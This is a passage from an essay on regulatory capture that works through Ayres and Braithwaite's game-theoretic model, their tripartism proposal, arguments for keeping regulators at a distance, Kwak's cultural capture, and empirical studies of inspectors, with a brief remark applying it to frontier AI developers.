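Ayres and Braithwaite assume that firms spend resources to raise α, by preparing submissions, cultivating friendships or offering bribes. In the mild-conflict case, a firm gains 1 by getting α just above 0.2, or a total of 2 by getting it just above 0.6. It will settle for the lower level only if the extra lobbying costs more than 1. If neither level is worth the cost, it won't lobby at all.

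A little capture can also help when the two sides meet repeatedly. In the costly-conflict case, an uncaptured regulator gains 2 by exploiting a firm that plays tit-for-tat and loses 3 when the firm retaliates in the next round, so it keeps cooperating only if Scholz's discount factor *w* is at least 2/3. With α at 0.1, the gain is 1.5 and the loss is 2.5, so a *w* of 0.6 is enough. The regulator would still punish cheating. But the firm's temptation to cheat has not changed, so it still needs a *w* of at least 2/3 to keep cooperating.

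### The three forms of capture

Ayres and Braithwaite distinguish three forms of capture by how the regulator and the firm behave before and after it. The payoffs below come from the mild-conflict case.

| Form | Before | After | Public's payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | Cheating and punishment | Joint cooperation | 3 to 4 | 3 to 4 |
| Zero-sum | Cheating and punishment | Tolerated cheating | 3 to 0 | 3 to 5 |
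| Inefficient | Joint cooperation | Tolerated cheating | 4 to 0 | 4 to 5 |

Inefficient capture is the worst kind because it destroys existing cooperation. It always lowers the total payoff, assuming that joint cooperation yields the most. "Zero-sum" is a misleading name, since the firm's gain need not equal the public's loss. Under zero-sum capture, the total falls from 6 to 5 in the mild-conflict case but rises from 2 to 5 in the costly-conflict case. An economist might call that rise an improvement because the firm could compensate the public and still come out ahead, but the firm doesn't have to pay anyone. Ayres and Braithwaite object that zero-sum capture rewards cheats over law-abiding competitors at the expense of people who did nothing wrong, and that lobbying itself uses up resources. They also expect that the harm to the community, from pollution for example, would usually be greater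 than the firm's gain.

Efficient capture leaves both sides better off because the model defines an uncaptured regulator as one who ignores harm to the firm, even though the firm is part of society. As *Overcoming Barriers to Better Regulation* (1993) summarises the argument, the firm makes the agency consider costs that the agency may have disregarded. When α is one half, the regulator counts the firm and the public equally. If 2R is greater than T + S, the restraint threshold is always below one half, so a regulator can treat the firm fairly without favouring it over the public.

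In the costly-conflict case, joint cooperation is not stable at one half, although Ayres and Braithwaite suggest it should be because the regulator then wants the largest total payoff. Once the firm has cheated, punishing it gives a total of 2 and letting it off gives 5, so a regulator who counts everyone equally lets it off. The firm can foresee this, so it cheats, and the total is 5 when it could have been 6. For cooperation to be stable, the regulator must give the firm's costs their proper weight and also be willing to punish cheating when, at that moment, punishment does more harm than good.

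### What the model assumes

The benefit of efficient capture depends on how often regulators exploit cooperative firms. If the law already requires a regulator to weigh costs to industry, the regulator has little need for lobbyists to remind it. Ayres and Braithwaite admit in the notes to *Tripartism* that many regulators probably don't want to exploit cooperative firms. They consider failure to punish cheats a more common problem, and capture can only make that problem worse.

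They also show that their results hold when the two sides have different payoffs. Let *h* be what the public loses when the regulator lets a cheat go, and *g* what the firm gains by escaping punishment. Their general formula implies that the regulator tolerates cheating once α exceeds *h*/(*h* + *g*). If the public loses nine times what the firm gains, α has to exceed 0.9. A regulator that still cares somewhat about the public should therefore be hard to capture when the possible harm is very large, provided it knows how large the harm is.

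Regulators often lack information. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that an environmental agency can rarely tell how many tons of pollution result from its decisions, and that firms may conceal evidence or make the facts needlessly complicated. A firm that convinces the regulator its emissions are harmless can get away with cheating even if α is zero. The regulator is still as loyal to the public as before, so a model that defines capture only by loyalty would not include this case.

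The model also assumes that the regulator can punish the firm as easily as the firm can cheat. The Trade Practices Commission, which Grabosky and Braithwaite considered the toughest enforcer in Australia, took the country's largest transport companies to court and lost. Its legal costs exceeded its annual budget, and it decided not to appeal. Officials at twenty-six agencies described political interference in enforcement. In the mild-conflict case, suppose the cost of a legal fight reduces the public's payoff for punishing a cheat from 3 to 1, while the firm's payoff stays at 3. The tolerance threshold then drops from 0.6 to one third. If punishment is no better for the public than letting the firm off, even an uncaptured regulator has no reason to punish, and an outside observer could easily mistake it for a captured one.

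Firms can also win regulators over without lobbying. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that officials may go easy on firms because conflict is unpleasant. Others may be thinking about their next job. DeChiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, argue that the prospect of an industry job can sway an official without any agreement, because both the firm and the official can see how the industry has treated helpful officials in the past. Whistleblower protection and other measures against bribery do little to prevent this, since there is no bargain to expose. In the Australian study, only nine agencies reported that industry was poaching their best people, so the prospect of industry jobs may have mattered less there.

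A single α may be too simple, because a rise in it makes a regulator both fairer to cooperative firms and softer on cheats. Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, studied Australian nursing-home inspectors and found three separate kinds of capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems firms face in meeting standards, and lacking toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. The other two kinds were predicted by hopes of a future job in the industry, but not by past jobs there. These effects were weak, but they suggest that an inspector can sympathise with a firm's difficulties and still punish it for cheating.

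### Whether "efficient capture" is capture

Carpenter and Moss would not count efficient capture as capture, because they apply the word only when policy moves away from the public interest. Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, agrees with Ayres and Braithwaite that closeness can benefit the public, but wants to stop calling a close relationship capture because the label implies harm before anyone has examined the results. Reiss argues that capture and collaboration differ only in degree or in outcome.

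One of Reiss's examples is the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates air safety in the United States. Since 1975 it has waived penalties for most safety problems that airlines and their staff report voluntarily. By one scholar's count, the policy has produced about 900,000 reports, many of them about things the agency could not have learned otherwise. Critics could call the waivers a favour to the industry. In another case, an agency official with close ties to the management of Southwest Airlines let the company fly planes that violated a safety directive, and some of the planes had fatigue cracks. Agency staff also warned the company about upcoming inspections.

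The model separates penalty waivers from the Southwest case better than Reiss's account does. An airline that reports its own fault is cooperating, so waiving the penalty rewards cooperation, whereas the officials who let Southwest fly unsafe planes were tolerating cheating. But an outsider has to find out what the airline did and what the officials knew to tell the two cases apart, and the waiver scheme keeps the airlines' reports from the public.

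Ayres and Braithwaite think training and professional norms can preserve the benefits of capture while preventing the harm. They want regulators to learn that exploiting a cooperative firm is unreasonable and that letting a cheating firm go unpunished is selling out. They also expect firms to find it easier to persuade a regulator to be fair than to overlook an offence.

To add their proposal to the costly-conflict case, suppose that disapproval from colleagues lowers a regulator's payoff by 2 for tolerating a cheat and by 1 for exploiting a cooperative firm. The tolerance threshold rises from 0.2 to (1 − 0 + 2)/5 = 0.6, and the restraint threshold falls from 0.4 to (5 − 3 − 1)/5 = 0.2. These are the thresholds of the mild-conflict case, so capture that could only do harm before can now lead to cooperation.

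Australian regulators already had one of these two norms. Grabosky and Braithwaite surveyed senior officials at eighty-seven agencies, and 94 percent agreed at least somewhat that advice and encouragement were better than prosecution. A similar majority rejected the idea that many prosecutions showed an agency was doing its job. There is much less sign of a norm against letting cheats go, and a third of the agencies had not prosecuted anyone in three years. An agency would also find it hard to maintain such a norm by itself, because colleagues can disapprove only of leniency they know about, and they may have adopted the industry's view too.

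## Tripartism: giving public-interest groups a place in enforcement

Ayres and Braithwaite do not leave it to an agency's own staff to stop one another from going easy on cheats. They want somebody outside the agency to know what it knows and to be able to act when it doesn't. Under tripartism, a public-interest group has three rights:

- The group and all its members can see all the information that the regulator has.
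- The group has a seat at the table when the regulator negotiates with the firm.
- The group has the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the law in question.

The group can take a cheating firm to court itself, or it can punish an official who has let the firm off. Axelrod's computer simulations suggested that compliance becomes much more stable when players also punish those who fail to punish cheats. Ayres and Braithwaite meant tripartism for enforcing existing rules, and they thought a single group would be too narrow a basis for writing new ones.

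Workplace safety is their simplest example. The workers in a unionised factory elect a safety representative, who accompanies the government inspector, as the company's safety officer does. The representative attends the meeting at the end of the inspection, asks questions, and receives the report and any later letters. If the inspector finds a dangerous machine and does nothing, the representative can take the same legal action the inspector could have taken. Most Australian states had recently passed reforms of roughly this kind. Victoria had 14,000 safety representatives and 200 government inspectors.

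These rights are of little use without money and expertise. A representative in a factory with no union might have nobody to ask about a chemical and no lawyer to take a case to court. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest publicly funded legal aid and information bureaus, and accept that tripartism will fail where the weaker side has neither power nor information.

The right to enforce had a precedent in *qui tam* suits, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf and can earn a bounty. English law relied on them heavily in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, and the US Congress revived them in 1986 for fraud against the federal government. Engstrom (2016) reports that about 3,000 of these suits recovered about $20 billion in five years. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies*, recommends them for countries where public enforcement fails. The American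 figures show that private people will enforce a law on a large scale when they know about an offence and can profit from exposing it. A campaign group under tripartism would have the regulator's information but no bounty, so it would need another way to pay its lawyers.

### Who the third party can be

Ayres and Braithwaite do not define the public interest in advance. For each law, they want the government to find the group best able to contest how officials enforce it, and they expect that group will usually have private motives. Unions, for example, look after their own members. Car-rental firms need reliable cars, so their trade association might be a good watchdog for a law on car quality. Flour millers may know more than anyone about a cosy arrangement that keeps the price of wheat high, because they pay that price. For brothel licensing, where people have long feared police corruption,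 they suggest the women's movement, the church or a prostitutes' union.

A watchdog with a private interest understands the product and has a reason to keep paying attention, but it serves the public only while their interests match. Millers, who buy wheat and sell flour, may object to a cartel in wheat but be happy with one in flour. Sometimes the obvious third party sides with the firm. Australian car workers' unions had long joined manufacturers in defending high tariffs at the expense of car buyers, and Ayres and Braithwaite thought it hopeless to expect one consumer representative on the industry's public authority to change that.

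They assume that a suitable group will exist for most laws, because a law that threatens business would probably not have passed unless somebody had campaigned for it. They admit that corporate tax is a difficult case, since states create taxes for their own needs. The best candidates they offer are campaigns such as Citizens for Tax Justice.

*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* (1993), a critique of Ayres and Braithwaite's book, argues that the book does not take the subtle and varied influence of interest groups seriously enough, and that its proposals are therefore unlikely to serve the general welfare. Ayres and Braithwaite did expect some groups to abuse their position, and their safeguard is to let rivals take it from them.

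### Who guards the guardians

A group that watches a regulator can sell out too, and so can any further body appointed to watch the group. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore propose contestable guardianship, in which rivals can challenge and replace any group or representative that acts as watchdog. They took the idea from the economic theory of contestable markets, which holds that even a market with very few sellers will have low prices if a new competitor could easily enter. In the simplest form of tripartism, groups compete to be the watchdog, and people within the winning group compete to represent it.

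Braithwaite had seen something similar as head of the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations in the early 1980s. The federation could afford representatives on only about fifty product-standards committees. It turned down seats on many others "for the time being" and asked for their drafts and minutes. It trusted the standards body to warn it when a safety question came up, because the body knew that the federation would probably find out anyway and cause trouble. Few consumers read their representatives' reports, but some staff and most of the executive did, and former representatives read them often enough that the federation occasionally removed somebody. Ayres and Braithwaite expect no more than this from contestability. They expect groups to be apathetic for long periods and occasionally raise an alarm.

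They also admit that few real markets are contestable. Several studies, including one by Ayres, found evidence that American airline routes were not, though some economists had thought they might be. A rival watchdog may find it just as hard to enter if it must first spend years learning a technical field. Members cannot replace a representative over a bad deal that they never hear about or do not understand, so Ayres and Braithwaite insist that information go to all the members and not just to the representative.

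Braithwaite (2006), in *Accountability and Responsibility Through Restorative Justice*, gives a more general answer, suggesting that guardians be arranged in a circle instead of a hierarchy so that each can check the others. For example, a court, a newspaper or a human-rights group might expose a prosecutor's abuse of power. Bendor and Swistak (2024), in *On Accountability and Hierarchy*, prove that a loop of some kind is unavoidable if everyone is to answer to someone else. If we trace who reviews an official, then who reviews that reviewer, and so on, the chain in an organisation of limited size must either end with somebody whom nobody reviews or return to somebody already in it.

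A loop guarantees that everyone has a reviewer, but the reviewer may be dishonest or incompetent. Bendor and Swistak also show that where work requires specialised knowledge, some specialists will have to answer to people who lack it. Safety representatives judge people with more specialised knowledge when they challenge an engineer's judgement, and so do workers when they decide whether to re-elect a representative.

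### How groups raise the price of capture

In the two-player model, the regulator tolerates cheating once α, the degree of capture, passes a threshold. Ayres and Braithwaite add *N* public-interest groups, each with the same payoffs as an uncaptured regulator and the power to enforce the law alone. A single body that is willing to prosecute can stop the firm from getting away with cheating. The degree of capture that matters is therefore that of the least captured body:

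effective capture = the lowest of α(agency), α(group 1), …, α(group *N*)

A firm that has completely won over the agency but has no influence on one group has an effective capture of zero. To cheat safely, it has to push all *N* + 1 bodies past the threshold. If this costs *c* per body, the firm pays (*N* + 1) × *c*, while its gain from cheating stays the same.

In the mild-conflict case, the payoffs are T = 5, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0, and the tolerance threshold is 0.6. Suppose that bringing one body to that threshold reduces the firm's payoff by 0.8. A firm that escapes punishment for cheating gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. If it has to capture only the agency, it comes out 1.2 ahead. If it also has to capture one public-interest group, it still comes out 0.4 ahead, so the simplest form of tripartism, which has only one group, would not remove the incentive to cheat. With two groups,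 the firm would lose 0.4 by cheating. A single group would be enough if the firm and the agency were already cooperating, because the firm would then gain only 1 by cheating, less than the 1.6 it would lose by capturing both bodies.

Extra groups also make it more expensive for a firm to win fair treatment, which is the beneficial kind of capture. Any one group can take a cooperative firm to court, so the firm needs each body to be above the restraint threshold of 0.2. If the cost of lobbying is proportional to α, this costs the firm about 0.27 per body. Fair treatment is worth 1 to the firm, because it raises the firm's payoff from 3 to 4.

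| Bodies to win over | Firm's net gain from tolerated cheating | Firm's net gain from fair treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Agency alone | 1.20 | 0.73 |
| Agency and one group | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Agency and two groups | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Agency and three groups | −1.20 | −0.07 |

When the firm faces only the agency, its best strategy is to buy tolerance and cheat. When one or two public-interest groups are also involved, its best strategy is to pay for fair treatment and comply. With three groups, neither is worth the money, so the firm stops lobbying and conflict returns. On these assumptions, adding watchdogs helps the public only up to a point. Ayres and Braithwaite don't want to deter firms from seeking fair treatment, so they propose that groups learn the same norm as regulators: leave cooperative firms alone and be tough on cheats.

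They think the model understates the protection in two ways. First, if all the existing groups took bribes, disgruntled members could leave and start new ones, and the firm would have to keep paying. Second, some activists can't be bribed. They suggest that nobody would be foolish enough to offer a bribe to Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner. The more groups there are, the more likely it is that one includes someone like him, in which case the money the firm spent on the others is wasted.

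The model may also overstate the protection, because it assumes that a firm has to win over each body separately. A firm could persuade the agency and every group at once with one misleading safety study. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that people may already believe that what is good for a large company is good for the country, in which case the firm need not spend anything to win them over. An extra group therefore adds the most protection when it relies on different evidence and assumptions from the agency and the other groups.

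*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that a government can guard against capture by dividing the work and means of monitoring between several regulators, even when all of them are self-interested. Tripartism instead gives the outside group the same information and powers as the regulator.

### The overzealous group

Ayres and Braithwaite worried most about groups that would be too aggressive. They had evidence that regulators are usually gentle, but none that campaigners would be. An activist may enjoy playing the hero. Union leaders can win more votes by fighting and losing than by settling quietly, and an environmental group that relies on conflict to attract donations may lose them if it becomes conciliatory. Some leaders care more about a political career than about their members' needs. If groups like these prosecute firms that comply,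 firms have less reason to comply.

They reply that exclusion makes groups more zealous. A group that is usually shut out has to take as much as it can whenever the law gives it an opening, because officials may undo its gains once it is shut out again. It has few practical results to show its members, so its leaders offer them symbolic victories, such as a new law that nobody enforces. A group with a permanent seat can get real improvements, and if its members hear about these, they are more likely to remove leaders who prefer a fight.

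Ayres and Braithwaite support this with a calculation about a group that has no information about a particular firm. Suppose the group thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the firm is complying. With the same payoffs as before, its expected results are:

- if it enforces: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.8
- if it holds back: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6

Enforcement is better whatever the probability that the firm is innocent, because T is greater than R and P is greater than S. A completely uninformed group will therefore always enforce, even against a firm it believes is almost certainly innocent.

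Information alone would not change this. In a single encounter, a group that knew the firm was complying would still get 5 by enforcing and 4 by holding back. It has a reason to hold back only if it expects to deal with the firm again or if enforcing against a cooperative firm has some other drawback. Suppose disapproval from the other parties lowers its payoff for enforcing against a complying firm by 2. Enforcement then yields 3 whether the firm complies or cheats, and the group does better to hold back if it is more than 75 percent sure that the firm is complying. Information now matters because it lets the group hold back when the firm complies and enforce when it cheats.

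A well-meaning group can also do harm if it often gets the facts wrong. Suppose a firm has captured the agency and has only one group to fear. The group tries to punish only cheating, but it misjudges the firm one time in five. The firm's expected payoff is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2 if it complies and 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4 if it cheats. The group's mistakes have made cheating the better choice, which is a strong argument for letting the group see the regulator's files.

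Ayres and Braithwaite cite the national union confederations of Australia and Sweden as real examples of powerful groups that prefer cooperation. One of the two men had watched the Australian leaders deal with business and government on an advisory council for four years. But union members lose their jobs if their employers fail, which gives a confederation a reason for restraint that an environmental or consumer group may not have. The examples do not show that a role in enforcement would moderate a group with nothing to lose from a firm's collapse.

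The United States had already given groups considerable access to the courts, which led to years of litigation. Groups that feared capture sued for rules that would narrow officials' discretion, and judges who had read the literature on capture often agreed with them. Ayres and Braithwaite blame this on letting groups in too late. A group that helps to negotiate a settlement has more influence over it, at less expense, than one that tries to overturn it afterwards. Ayres and Braithwaite would keep the groups' right to sue, because without it nobody would take the groups seriously in the negotiations. A zealous group that sued would have to persuade a judge against the evidence of both the regulator and the firm.

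### Power, trust and shaming

Ayres and Braithwaite add what they call an empowerment theory to account for the unequal power that the game leaves out. The people a law protects are often numerous and scattered, while the firms that bear its costs are few and well organised. Voters may be strong enough to get the law passed but absent when officials decide how to apply it. A public-interest group with the power to enforce the law would represent them at that stage, which Ayres and Braithwaite consider valuable for democracy even if the outcome is no better.

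Ayres and Braithwaite also expect a better outcome. Suppose the law requires a firm to remove 100 tons of pollution. The regulator asks for 100, the firm offers 60, and they settle halfway at 80. Now add a group that demands 120. If the settlement falls halfway between the highest and lowest demands, it rises to 90, which is closer to what the law requires. The group would make the outcome worse only if it demanded more than 180 tons, because the settlement would then exceed 120, further from the legal standard than 80 is. Ayres and Braithwaite think this is unlikely, because groups rarely have as much power as industry, and because firms can usually appeal if a regulator asks for more than the law does. The argument depends on the law setting the right standard.

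Power can also create trust. A manager may have little reason to care what a particular worker thinks until coworkers elect that worker as safety representative, with the power to stop production. The manager then has good reason to build a relationship with the worker. If they trust each other, they can settle most problems themselves without handing the decision to a court. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that both gain power this way, because they can find solutions that neither would have found by fighting each other.

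A public-interest group can help a regulator who wants to punish a firm without losing its goodwill. The regulator can point out to the firm that if the agency does nothing, the group will go to court and the dispute will last longer for everyone. Some regulators already leak information to campaigners for this reason. Tripartism also gives officials who are lenient because they dislike conflict a reason to be stricter, since leniency towards a firm that cheats would now start a conflict with the group.

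The argument also relies on shaming. Ayres and Braithwaite believe that most people obey most laws because breaking them seems wrong, and that they learn this partly from other people's disapproval. Braithwaite had argued earlier that disapproval works best when it condemns the act but still treats the person with respect. People who feel rejected tend to become angry and resist. A campaigner who has to meet the same executives next month has more reason to show them respect than one who attacks their company through the newspapers. Over time, executives may come to see some offences as unthinkable, and regulators and campaigners may come to see taking a bribe the same way.

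Face-to-face contact changes how officials behave. The political scientist Robert Kagan found that during the American wage and price freeze of 1971, people who made their case in person were twice as likely to get an accommodating response as those who wrote. This held for small businesses, giant corporations and unions. The finding doesn't show whether they deserved that response, but a public-interest group's representative may become more accommodating in the same way. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that trust makes capture easier, but reply that a weight of up to one half on the firm's interests is desirable and that the group's right to enforce makes cheating riskier. In the costly-conflict case, however, a much smaller weight is enough to make a regulator tolerate cheating, and a group with the same payoffs would tolerate it too.

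### Cost, weakness, selection and secrecy

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that although three parties take longer to agree than two, leaving the public-interest group out can waste more time. They imagine a firm that agrees a pollution plan with its regulator and pays for the equipment. An environmental group then protests publicly against the plan, and the regulator makes the firm install what the group wanted as well, so the firm pays twice despite having cooperated. This would have been less likely if the group had taken part in the negotiations. Ayres and Braithwaite also expect groups to skip meetings where little is at stake or where they trust the regulator and the firm. But they admit that they have not compared the costs of regulation with and without a third party.

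Many groups will be too weak to do the job. The early studies Ayres and Braithwaite had seen suggested that apathy and deference were bigger problems than zealotry. Their scheme depends on only a few workers reading the inspection report on the notice board and making a fuss if something is wrong. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that many safety representatives will prosecute their own employers, and think this would probably take salaried lawyers. But if the state pays for the lawyers, the group depends on the government whose officials it is supposed to criticise.

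Governments would also be tempted to choose friendly critics. The notes to *Tripartism* discuss two ways to limit this. Political parties could say in their election platforms which groups they would admit and on what terms, or each citizen could receive a voucher to give to a group, and the state would admit the groups that collected the most. Ayres and Braithwaite would also exclude any group that is not democratically run and remove groups that lose public support. These tests might suit a consumer federation, but they fit badly with the flour millers, who would be included for their knowledge and would probably receive few vouchers.

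The hardest objection is that a public-interest group's presence may stop the regulator and the firm from speaking frankly. Ayres and Braithwaite see no easy general solution. In some Australian agencies, the parties met sometimes in pairs and sometimes together, which worked fairly well. Ayres and Braithwaite would allow private talks as long as all three parties could eventually see and discuss the agreement. But tripartism also entitles the group to all the regulator's information, including what the firm said in those talks. A manager who might have admitted a fault to a trusted inspector would also be admitting it to a group with the power to sue.

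Ayres and Braithwaite make a theoretical case for tripartism and do not claim to have solved these problems. They write that it "is not a practical proposal ready for implementation". They hope public-interest groups can be credible watchdogs, but do not expect them to become equal partners with industry and government.

Braithwaite chose to begin with nursing homes because he thought few people had less power than their residents. Most could not move elsewhere, many were afraid to complain, and 38 percent of those in American homes were physically restrained. Under his plan, residents would elect a council, whose representatives would meet the inspector and help decide what the home had to fix. The council could take the home to court, with lawyers from state-funded advocacy groups. It could also check whether the home kept its promises. If the home agreed to stop serving cold food, for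 example, residents would know at every meal whether it had, while the inspector might not return for a year.

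## The case for keeping regulators at a distance

Ayres and Braithwaite would let regulators and firms grow close, and would rely on an outside group to notice when the relationship goes wrong. Other writers would rather prevent such relationships from forming. They doubt that outsiders will ever see enough of what happens between an inspector and a manager, and they trust the usual precautions more than Ayres and Braithwaite do.

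### Rules, rotation and separation

In 1970 James Turner, an investigator who worked with Ralph Nader, published a report on the US Food and Drug Administration. Reiss quotes his conclusion that "when the law allows administrative discretion, industry, not the consumer, benefits." Turner objected to the agency's presumption that almost every manufacturer would put the public before profit. He also criticised it for trying to educate firms that broke the rules instead of punishing them.

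The argument applies even when officials are honest. An inspector who can waive a penalty can do a firm a favour, and a manager who sees the same inspector every month can work out how to ask for it. Fixed penalties leave the inspector no such favour to grant, and rotating inspectors stops managers from getting to know them so well. Carrigan and Harrington (2015) argue in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* that agencies get more compliance for the money by concentrating inspections and fines on firms with bad records, but that this requires discretion, which exposes them to pressure from interest groups. The enforcement pyramid requires at least as much discretion, because officials decide at every step whether a firm has reformed.

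Staff at the US Minerals Management Service became very close to the companies they dealt with. The agency collected royalties from companies that extracted oil and gas from the seabed and some federal land. Under one programme it took a share of the oil or gas instead of cash and sold it, so its staff worked with the companies as traders. Reiss reports that government investigators found staff had accepted food, drinks and lodging from the industry, in breach of federal ethics rules, and that there was alcohol and drug abuse at parties the companies organised.

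Rotating inspectors can make this kind of relationship unprofitable for a firm. Suppose tolerated cheating is worth 2 a year to the firm, as in the mild-conflict case, and winning over a new inspector costs it 3. If inspectors stay for five years, the firm gains 10 for its 3. If the agency sends a new inspector every year, the firm would pay 3 to gain 2.

Ayres and Braithwaite object that rotating inspectors also destroys the repeated dealings that cooperation depends on. A supporter of rotation can answer that the firm still faces the same agency. If last year's inspector recorded the firm's cheating, this year's inspector can punish it, so the threat behind tit-for-tat remains. But the agency would still lose the personal trust that leads a firm's staff to give inspectors tips.

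Strict rules protect less than they appear to, because officials can decline to apply them. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the American law professor James Kwak gives an example from the years before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated American savings banks, let one of them, IndyMac, backdate new capital, which made the bank look sounder than it was and spared it additional restrictions. The agency was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised, and it seems to have competed for those institutions by promising to be lax. Removing that incentive would have required a different source of income, and rotating the agency's inspectors would not have done it.

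### Persuasion and power

Some criminologists object less to closeness than to the leniency that comes with it. By the late 1980s several scholars had defended inspectors who advised companies and seldom prosecuted them. In *Ideology, Hegemony, and Empiricism*, Pearce and Tombs (1990) argued that this defence rested on two claims, neither of them convincing in logic or in fact. The first was that corporate offences differ so much from other crimes that the law has to treat them differently. The second was that companies are usually well-meaning citizens who break the law through incompetence, and so need a consultant more than a policeman. To critics like Pearce and Tombs, "persuasion" is often a euphemism for not enforcing the law against the powerful.

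Keith Hawkins, whose research on British water-pollution inspectors was part of the work under attack, replied in the same issue of the journal with *Compliance Strategy, Prosecution Policy, and Aunt Sally* (Hawkins, 1990). He argued that companies commit vast numbers of violations, many of which most people would consider minor, and that agencies have few resources to deal with them. In his view, some discretion is therefore inevitable, and at times it will include advice and persuasion. He added that no single strategy gets every company to comply. An Aunt Sally is a fairground dummy that people throw things at, so the title implies that Pearce and Tombs had attacked a position they had invented.

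Hawkins shows that regulators have to choose whom to prosecute, but does not show that they choose well. If scarce resources fully explained why prosecutions are rare, the few that are brought should fall on the worst offenders. Yet in the Australian study, the agencies that dealt mainly with very large companies won hardly any convictions. It makes little difference to Pearce and Tombs's argument whether officials spared these companies out of familiarity or fear, because a burglar would not be spared for either reason.

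Ayres and Braithwaite escape part of the criticism. They accept that some firms act purely out of self-interest, and they keep prosecution and the loss of a licence in reserve. Braithwaite would also extend persuasion to ordinary offenders, which answers the complaint that he favours business in principle. But ordinary offenders cannot outspend the prosecutor or lobby a minister, so the same policy may still produce different results for them than for firms. Tombs held to his view twenty years later. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, had suggested that criminal law might be an expensive way to deter misconduct in regulated fields. Tombs and Whyte (2010), in *IER Response to Law Commission's Consultation Paper*, rejected many of the Commission's assumptions under the heading "Regulatory Surrender?"

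### Capture without bribes

An honest official who wants to enforce the law may still come to see it as the industry does. Kwak calls this cultural capture. He argues that it happens because regulators are more likely to accept a position, regardless of its merits, when it comes from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, or people in their social circle.

Each influence has some support from experiments. Swiss army officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although they had been assigned to platoons at random. In another study, some participants received a "star", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but in fact more or less at random, and other players then offered them more money. Supermarket cashiers' speed depended on how productive the colleagues behind them were, but only if they often worked the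 same shifts, which suggests that people care what others think of them when they expect to keep meeting.

Kwak argues that all three influences favoured the banks before the crisis. Many regulators had worked in finance or would do so later. Between 2009 and the middle of 2010, 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists. When staff from a new consumer-protection bureau visited a large bank in 2010, an employee of the bank's main regulator said "No, I'm one of you" to a bank executive who had mistaken the employee for one of the visitors.

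Finance was also rich, glamorous and increasingly mathematical. Officials who could not follow a bank's risk model had to choose between an old rule that everyone knew was crude and a new method that famous economists supported. Consumer groups had no comparable prestige and seldom took part in the discussions. The head of the US derivatives regulator estimated in 2011 that more than 90 percent of the agency's 475 meetings over the previous five months had been with large financial institutions or other corporations.

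Cultural influence is harder to guard against than the lobbying in Ayres and Braithwaite's model. An official who favours a firm for personal gain would switch sides for a better offer, but one who has adopted the industry's outlook would not, and does not notice that anything needs correcting. Kwak suspects that cultural influence matters more where the law has made bribery difficult, so rules against corruption may push industries towards it. He expects it to be strongest where regulators and industry representatives are alike and know each other socially, where the industry has high status and an attractive social purpose, and where the issues are technically complex. Most of these conditions apply to frontier AI developers.

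Cultural capture is also very hard to prove. In one case that Kwak describes, a customer sued Citibank over credit card late fees. While the case was in court, the bank's regulator proposed a rule that counted such fees as interest, which freed Citibank from the customer's state law. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won. The rule looks like a favour to the bank, but a regulator could honestly believe that sparing banks fifty different sets of rules would make credit cheaper. Kwak (2016) fully concedes the problem in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*. Regulatory decisions always have several possible causes, and nobody collects data on social ties such as how many regulators and lobbyists have children at the same school.

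The same human tendencies also influenced regulators when they were strict, so they alone cannot explain the deregulation of the 1990s and 2000s. Kwak thinks rapid innovation, more complex products, heavier lobbying and a widening pay gap strengthened their effect. He mentions the US Environmental Protection Agency as a contrast, because people who want to protect the environment go to work there and bring that identity with them.

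Kwak thinks it would be impossible for regulators to avoid the firms they oversee, and probably unwise, since the same relationships help people share information. He would make former officials wait longer before lobbying their old agencies, and appoint people inside agencies to argue against the prevailing view. He also lists tripartism among the possible remedies.

### Evidence on inspectors and their careers

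If contact with industry captures regulators, it should affect how they enforce the rules. Makkai and Braithwaite looked for this effect among Australian nursing-home inspectors and found little. Inspectors' careers and ambitions were weakly linked to their attitudes, but neither careers nor attitudes explained much about how toughly they enforced the rules. They concluded that capture depends on an official's situation and is not a lasting trait acquired from past employers. They called restrictions on moving between the regulator and the industry a flawed policy.

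Their finding that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency supports the case for distance. If the replacements are no tougher than average, an agency can grow more lenient even if no inspector changes their mind. Nursing homes are also an easy test of a regulator's independence, because few inspectors are likely to be overly impressed by a nursing home manager. The results may not carry over to investment banks.

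Research on other industries has found more of an effect. Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I just cannot get you out of my head*, cite a study by Jeffrey Cohen of decisions at the US Federal Communications Commission between 1955 and 1974. Commissioners who had worked in the industry were more supportive of its interests throughout their time in office. The study is better evidence than a survey because it examines decisions and not just attitudes. But it covers only commissioners, and the politicians who choose them may already know their views.

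Veltrop and de Haan surveyed 254 supervisors at the two Dutch financial regulators. About half of Dutch financial supervisors come from the industry, and respondents had spent an average of 4.9 years in it. Respondents rated statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult" on a scale from one to seven, and rated their own work as they thought their boss would. Supervisors with more years in finance identified more with the sector, and those who identified more with it rated their own work lower, once the analysis controlled for other influences, such as how strongly they identified with their profession.

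The effects were small. An extra 6.4 years in finance (one standard deviation) went with a rise of 0.18 standard deviations in identification, and a rise of one standard deviation in identification went with a fall of 0.17 standard deviations in performance. Multiplied together, these link the extra 6.4 years to a fall of about 0.03 standard deviations in performance. Without the statistical adjustments, identification and performance were almost unrelated. The survey also did not measure leniency, and a boss won over by the banks might rate a lenient supervisor highly.

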